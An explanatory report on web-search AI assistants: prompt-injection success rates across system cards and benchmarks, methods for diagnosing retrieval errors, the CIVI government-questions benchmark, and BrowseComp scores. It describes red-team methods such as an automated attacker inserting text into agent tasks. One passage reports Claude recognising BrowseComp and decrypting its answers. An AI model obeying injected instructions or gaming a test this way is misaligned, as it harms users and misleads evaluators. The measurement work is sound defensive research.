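System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, now often include attack success rates. The table's figures for Anthropic's models come from VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and those for OpenAI's models come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The last two rows come from *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), which tests the software around DeepSeek's agent, and *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering several model families.

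| System | Setting | Conditions | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Graphical interface | One attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 attempts, safeguards on | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Browser, 129 environments | Per attempt, no safeguards | 31.5% |
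| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, 129 environments | Per attempt, safeguards on | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | General test by Gray Swan | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Anthropic's own software | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Agents reading outside content | Average | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | Agents reading outside content | Average | 2.94% |
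| DeepSeek Harness (August) | Agent tasks | 14,560 runs | 5.6% |
| Several model families (October) | Agent tasks in *INFUSE* | No defences | 19.6% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the attackers, tasks and definitions of success differ. But the two browser rates for Opus 4.8 come from the same set of environments, where turning on safeguards cut the attack success rate from about one attempt in three to one in 200. With safeguards on and the model's extended reasoning off, no attack succeeded, according to VentureBeat.

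The number of attempts matters just as much. If each attack on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance, the chance that at least one of 20 would succeed is

1 − (1 − 0.178)²⁰ ≈ 0.98

The measured success rate was only 78.6% after 200 attempts, so almost every attack must have failed in some scenarios. Attacks succeeded easily in others, and a real attacker would look for those. Even a low success rate per attempt can produce many successes when a page has many visitors. If 10,000 agents visited a malicious page and 0.5% obeyed its instructions, the attacker would succeed 50 times.

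Opus 5's score of zero failures in 129 scenarios is a real improvement, and Anthropic's system card lists prompt injection among the model's largest safety gains. But if the scenarios are independent, that result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% (3 divided by the number of scenarios). The estimate also assumes that the scenarios resemble future attacks, and real attackers will design theirs to be different. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

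GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks that OpenAI's automated attacker sent directly in the chat, TechRepublic reports. Its failure rate for attacks in outside content, 3.77%, is about 75 times higher. The attacks were different, so the gap can't be put down to where the text appeared alone, but it does show that a low failure rate in chat is weak evidence that an assistant will resist attacks in web pages. OpenAI describes its later model GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol.

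Comparisons between companies' models are especially unreliable when the attacker was trained against one company's models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Gray Swan tested another model with Shade, an automated attacker. The firm recorded coding and personal agents doing 85 tasks and identified where an outsider could plausibly insert text. It then replayed each task with Shade's text inserted and checked whether the model carried out the attacker's goal within one turn. Shade had trained against Claude models, so its attacks may work less well on others and make them look safer than they are. Replaying one model's recorded task on another can also produce odd behaviour.

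Judges also disagree about what counts as a success. In the DeepSeek test, the same 14,560 runs were scored in two ways. Under the first method, 5.6% of runs were full successes and 2.0% were partial compliance. Under the second, the figures were 5.3% and 7.3%. The attack therefore had some influence in either 7.6% or 12.6% of runs. Under the first method, the agent explicitly refused in 68.4% of runs, and in another 21.6% the attacker's text reached the model but had no effect that met the criteria.

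*INFUSE*'s high average partly reflects the models it includes. Some, such as GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemma 3, are older or smaller than those now used in leading assistants. The paper also measured how much attacks hurt agents' performance on their real tasks. GPT-4o mini's task success rate fell from 77.5% to 62.6%, and Gemma's from 72.5% to 60.2%, as judged by a language model. An attack can therefore spoil an answer without achieving the attacker's goal.

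Anthropic tests its browser extension with an attacker that combines many known techniques and adapts as it goes. PYMNTS describes a 1% success rate for this kind of attacker as a meaningful risk. Willison (2026) was similarly cautious in June, after all 6,000 attempts in a public challenge had failed. Willison credits the labs' training with making attacks much harder, but still advises against using these systems where a successful attack could cause irreversible damage. An assistant that can only read public pages and report a parking fee carries much less of that risk than one that can also pay for the permit.

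## Finding out which stage caused a wrong answer

After a model decides to search, six steps remain before the user has an answer: writing the query, choosing results, fetching pages, parsing them, cutting the text down and writing the reply. If each step works 95% of the time and failures are independent, the chance that all six work is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

Making one of these steps perfect would raise the overall success rate only to 77%. To reach 95%, each step would have to work about 99.1% of the time. A developer therefore needs to know which steps fail most before deciding what to repair.

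Failures at different steps are often not independent. A small council's page may be missing from the index, depend on scripts and have no copies elsewhere, so several steps can fail on the same question. With each of the six steps failing on 5% of questions, the overall success rate would be 95% if they all failed on the same questions and 70% if no two failed on the same one. One step can also make up for another's failure, since a model that can't open the council's page may find the fee on another site.

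One mistake can also produce two visible errors. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested models on facts that had changed since the models were trained, such as which club a footballer plays for. The cited page contradicted the model's answer in 27 of 33 citations when the answer was outdated, and in 6 of 694 when it was current. Part of this gap is expected, because a page with the new fact must contradict an old answer. A tally of faults would count those 27 cases both as wrong answers and as bad citations, although reading the cited page properly could have prevented both.

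### Four diagnostic tests

#### Turning search off

Running the same question without search shows what the model can answer from memory. In the news study, removing search lowered the models' accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points. In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's study, models without search correctly answered at least 98.5% of the questions about widely known facts but only 19–39% of those about recent news, largely because they often declined to answer.

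The test can also show that search makes answers worse. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that turning search on lowered chatbots' accuracy on safety benchmarks in every condition, by 1.5 to 7.9 points. But the test can't identify the source of a particular wrong answer. If a model gives Harnwick's old £60 fee with search off, it may have answered from memory in the original run too, or it may have found £60 in the 2025 article.

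#### Handing the model the right page

Putting the right page in the prompt rules out the query, the choice of results and the fetch as causes of a wrong answer. If the answer is still wrong, better searching would not have helped. Walters and colleagues tried this with outdated claims about sport. The open model Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of 50 false claims when it had to find the page in a list of search results, and none when the page was in the prompt. In all 14 failures, the model had not opened any page. For gpt-oss-20b, errors fell from 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. For the smaller qwen3-8b, they fell only from 16 of 49 to 8 of 49.

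A model that passes this test may still misuse the page during a real search, because a page is harder to use among ten search results than on its own. Walters and colleagues tested for this by giving every model the same frozen list of ten results, which always included the right page. Freezing the results makes a test repeatable but can change how a model behaves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered without opening a page in 53.6% of cases with its own search tool, but in only 9.9% with the frozen list.

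Researchers can also examine the internal workings of open models. A model processes text through a series of layers, and a technique called the logit lens estimates which words the model ranks highest at each layer. Walters and colleagues gave qwen3-8b a prompt that named a player's old club, followed by a page that named the new one. When the model answered wrongly, the new club ranked above the old one in some of the upper layers, but the old one overtook it near the final layer. The page had therefore influenced the model without changing its answer. This evidence covers only sports transfers and doesn't establish what caused the reversal.

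#### Reading the logged calls

A log can show whether the model searched, what it searched for and which pages it opened. When Walters and colleagues asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was chief executive of PayPal, it ran one search, received 18 results and opened none of them. It answered yes, although Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier.

Logs can also reveal a poor query. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded the data that ChatGPT's servers sent to the browser. For questions in Chinese, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant searched only in English in more than two-thirds of runs. Searching only in English could miss local sources, as may have happened with the Hindi news questions.

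But each provider's log is incomplete. According to *What Drives AI Citations* (2026), Google's developer interface returns Gemini's queries and the sources it used, but no ranked list of results. OpenAI's returns the queries and all the sources. The paper used this fuller record to confirm that all 22,315 addresses cited by a small OpenAI model came from its searches. But RESONEO found that most citations in ChatGPT's instant mode linked to addresses outside the search results. A log from the developer interface is therefore weak evidence about where a link in the app came from.

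#### Watching a test page

A tester can also plant a code on a page and watch the server's log. RESONEO did this to work out when ChatGPT's stored copies were made, and Search Engine World did it to find out which assistants run scripts. The method works on consumer apps because the tester needs no access to the provider's systems.

The visitor's name in a server log can be misleading. Suzgun and colleagues cite a report by the security company DataDome in which one request to Grok produced 16 visits from 12 IP addresses, none of which identified itself as Grok. Giving each test its own unpublished URL solves this, because hardly anyone else could know the URL. But the assistant has to fetch a new page live, so the result may not hold for established pages.

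#### The tests applied to the permit fee

Suppose the assistant told the resident that a second permit costs £60. The table shows what each test might reveal.

| Test | Possible result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Search off | The model says it doesn't know | The £60 came from a page or snippet |
| Council's text, including £84, in the prompt | The model answers £84 | The model can read the page, so the fault lies elsewhere |
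| Logged calls | The model opened the council's page | The query and the choice of page were good enough |
| Test page with a fee loaded by a script | The server receives no request for the script | The £84 probably never reached the model |

Together, these results point to parsing. The log alone would have suggested that the model had the right fee and ignored it.

### CIVI: government questions for ten models

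Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CIVI*, used supplied pages and logs to classify every wrong answer from ten models. Their test set has 4,097 questions based on 576 pages from public bodies in Canada, the United States and Australia. The pages are spread evenly across federal, state or provincial, and local government, and across public order, economic affairs, health and social protection.

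Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the questions, and two researchers checked all 4,354 candidates, rejecting any that either of them found faulty. Each question has eight options, one or more of them correct, and a model scores only if it selects exactly the right set. For example, a question about how to get a national police check in Australia has two correct options, and a model that selects only one of them gets no credit.

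All ten models searched through the same service, Exa. Each could make up to three rounds of searches and retrieve at most ten pages per question. Five people each answered the same 150 of the questions, with any search engine and unlimited time, and averaged 92.7%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 78.3% on the full set and 77.3% on those 150.

| Model | Correct | Searched, all questions | Searched, federal | Searched, local |
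|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.3% | 62.4% | 41.1% | 85.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 69.8% | 40.4% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 68.5% | 47.4% | 19.1% | 81.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.4% | 13.5% | 5.0% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 60.2% | 22.7% | 9.0% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.2% | 69.1% | 41.7% | 91.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 55.3% | 75.0% | 57.2% | 90.0% |
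| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.1% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Frequent searching did not guarantee a good score. Both Claude models searched almost every time and still scored only about 63% and 45%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best partly because it could answer more questions without searching. The published figures imply that it would have scored about 73% with search off, only five points lower than with search on. Mistral Large 3 gained 23 points from search, rising from 32.0% to 55.3%. Gemini 3 Flash seems to have done slightly worse with search available (62.4%) than without it (about 66.5%).

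Search added an average of 10.0 points across the ten models. A fixed routine that searched once with the exact wording of the question and pasted in the top three results added less than one point. But a similar routine had easily beaten the models' own searching on Kale's simpler questions. CIVI's answers are harder to find, so a model that can reword its query has an advantage.

The models averaged 56.7% on local questions, compared with 65.6% on federal ones, even though most searched far more often for local answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that training data includes fewer local government pages. That may explain why models know less about local services, but not why searching failed to close the gap. Local pages may also be harder to find.

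### How ARISE classifies errors

Liu and colleagues call their diagnostic procedure ARISE. For each wrong answer, it works as follows:

1. Run the question again with search off and the source page in the prompt. If the model is still wrong, the error is a comprehension failure.
2. If the model is now right, check the log of the original run. If the model never searched, the error is a search bypass.
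3. If it searched but did not retrieve the source page, the error is a retrieval failure.
4. If it retrieved the source page and still answered wrongly, the error is a grounding failure.

Averaged over the ten models, search bypass accounted for 34.5% of errors and retrieval failure for 37.6%. The remaining 27.9% were grounding and comprehension failures. Comprehension failures made up 2.3–4.8% of each model's errors, so grounding failures must account for about a quarter of the total.

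Individual models differed widely from these averages. Bypass and retrieval failures together caused 92.9% of errors for Gemini 3 Flash, as expected for a model that rarely searched, and 48.9% for DeepSeek V3.2. In nearly half of its errors, DeepSeek had retrieved the source page and could answer correctly when given that page alone. Telling DeepSeek to search more would help little, because it already searched almost every time.

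In one comprehension failure, GPT-5.4 was asked when a child at secondary school still qualifies for Australia's Child Care Subsidy. According to the page, the child must need supervision and be either 13 or under, or 14 to 18 with a disability. GPT-5.4 repeated both conditions correctly, but then selected an option covering every child aged 13 to 18 who needs supervision and left out the correct option for children aged 13 or under.

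The labels depend on the order of the checks. When a model answers from memory, ARISE records a bypass, even if a search would also have missed the page. Results from the models that always searched suggest that searches would often miss it, so fixing every bypass would remove fewer than 34.5% of the errors. Liu and colleagues also contrast failures to retrieve with gaps in what the models know. This contrast is odd for bypasses, because in a bypass the model relied on its memory and was wrong.

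ARISE identifies the source page by its address, so if a model found the same rule on another government page and misread it, ARISE would record a retrieval failure. It also has no category for errors in parsing or cutting. If a search service returned the council's page without the £84 fee, ARISE would record a grounding failure, although the model never received the fee. A developer would need to save the returned text to tell these cases apart.

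The set-up also limits the conclusions. Using one search service for every model makes the comparison fair, but ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have their own search systems, so the scores may not match those of the products. The limit of three rounds and ten pages may have stopped some models too early. The answer options give the models clues that ordinary users don't provide, and the exact scoring penalises partly correct answers. The five people in the comparison were volunteers from the researchers' personal networks, and ordinary users in a hurry would probably score below 92.7%.

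### Why three breakdowns disagree less than they seem to

Two other studies covered earlier also blame finding the page more than reading it.

| Study | Errors counted | Finding the right page | Using the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | All | 72.1%, including 34.5% without a search | 27.9% |
| Kale | Only those after a search | About 83–89%, depending on the model and question set | 10.7–17.1% |
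| Suzgun and colleagues | All | 71.5% | 3.3% misreading, 25.2% other causes |

As before, Kale's ranges leave out GPT-5's results on fresh facts.

The near match between 72.1% and 71.5% is a coincidence, because Suzgun and colleagues have no separate category for bypasses. Comparing Liu and colleagues' results with Kale's requires excluding the bypasses, which leaves retrieval failures at about 57% of the remaining errors and grounding and comprehension failures at about 43%. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it suggests using the page is a much bigger problem in CIVI than in Kale's test.

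The difference in questions probably explains much of this. Kale used short factual questions, such as the name of a chief executive, while the rules on government pages often have conditions and exceptions. Kale also attributes each error to the earliest failure, which increases the share attributed to queries. The leased-car rule is more like a CIVI question than one of Kale's, so an assistant could well find the right PDF and still get the rule wrong.

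These results are compatible with the high rates of unfaithful citations in *Verified Misguidance*, because Suzgun and colleagues graded one short answer per question, while *Verified Misguidance* graded every citation. Suppose an assistant writes six sentences about the permit, each with one citation. The £84 fee is correct and supported, but the cited pages don't support the two sentences about delivery and refunds. The answer would get full marks if only the fee were graded, even though a third of its citations would fail.

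The percentages are also shares of different totals. Misreading caused 3.3% of the errors in the news study, which is 49 answers, or about 0.4% of all 12,600. *Verified Misguidance* reports failures as a share of all citations. Walters and colleagues found unfaithful citations in between 1.0% and 9.4% of graded answers, depending on the model, but they counted only contradictions, not claims that are missing from the page.

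Links are also a poor guide to whether an answer is right. In the news study, Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of its answers, but ranked third for accuracy. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% and ranked fifth. Across the six systems, the correlation between citation rate and accuracy was small and not statistically significant.

### Why a test can point to the wrong cause

#### The web and the results change

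A wrong answer may be impossible to reproduce an hour later because the page or the search results have changed. Even if the web has not changed, repeating the question once is not enough, because the assistant can retrieve different pages each time. Jiang and colleagues asked ChatGPT 80 questions, 20 times each, with each of two models. Depending on the model, 41% to 45% of the pages retrieved for a question appeared in only one of the 20 runs, and fewer than 10% appeared in at least 14.

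The model can also change without notice. Jiang and colleagues found two sessions in which ChatGPT switched to a fallback model after 14 and 16 successful runs. A tester who didn't check which model was running would have blamed the search for differences that came from the model.

#### The developer interface is not the product

Most studies use developer interfaces because they are easier to automate than apps, but the two only partly match. Jiang and colleagues, whose research Southern covered in Search Engine Journal, sent 80 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, to both OpenAI's interface and ChatGPT. The interface's search results included only about 23% of the addresses ChatGPT cited and 38% of the sites. Adding up to five pages of Google results for each question raised the shares to 26–28% of addresses and about half of the sites.

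These figures exaggerate the difference between the two systems. A page counted as cited if ChatGPT used it in any of the 20 runs, and ChatGPT often didn't retrieve the same pages twice. The researchers also counted supporting pages that ChatGPT might not display to the user. But the results still show that a developer can't assume the interface and the app found the same page.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, found a gap between chatbots and developer interfaces even without search. They sent the same test questions to seven chatbots and to the closest matching models on the developer interfaces, with the tools turned off. For Gemini, they could only instruct it not to search. Models scored 3.4 points higher on average on the developer interfaces. For GPT-5.4 Thinking the gap was 4.6 points, about the same as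 the average difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 on the developer interface.

Copying what outsiders know of the apps' system prompts barely reduced the gap, and changing the other available settings didn't reliably remove it. Wang and colleagues can't rule out that the companies run different versions of the models in their apps, a problem that *Sources of Truth* (2026) also notes for free products.

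Search can affect a model's results differently in the developer interface and in the chat app. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, turning search on lowered the score on one safety test by 7.9 points through the developer interface but by only 1.5 points in the chat app. An investigation of a wrong answer in an app should therefore start by repeating the question several times in that app.

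#### Test answers leak online

An assistant with web access may find the answers to a test online, as has happened with BrowseComp, the test of hard-to-find facts. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that answers leak through academic papers, blog posts and the code-sharing site GitHub. In some cases Claude also recognised the test and decrypted its answers. A correct answer obtained in this way does not show that the query, the fetch or the reading worked.

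### Scores on BrowseComp

Scores on BrowseComp have risen quickly. The table lists results from Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, an October 2026 update by Steel.dev, and OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many companies' models.

| Model | Score | Set-up or source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.2% | Top of the October list |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | Anthropic's published score |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0% | OpenRouter test with Perplexity's search, up to 25 turns |
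| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.5% | Team of agents |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% | Search, browsing and Python code |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.4% | OpenAI's published score |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | One agent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | Revised official score |

Gaps of one or two points mean little. OpenRouter's 89.0% has a 95% confidence range of 86.2% to 91.3%, which includes the 90.4% that another published table gives GPT-5.6 Sol. Larger gaps can come from the set-up. In Anthropic's dynamic filtering test, Opus 4.6 scored at least 22 points below its official 83.7%. OpenRouter tries to isolate the effect of the search provider by changing it while keeping the model fixed.

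Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.9% on BrowseComp but 78.3% on CIVI, even though CIVI's answers come from ordinary government pages. CIVI allowed fewer searches and used stricter scoring, which probably explains some of the difference. BrowseComp's questions are also obviously obscure, so a model has little reason to answer them from memory, whereas it may answer a question about a council fee without searching because the question looks easy. The CIVI score is therefore the better guide for a resident asking about a parking permit.
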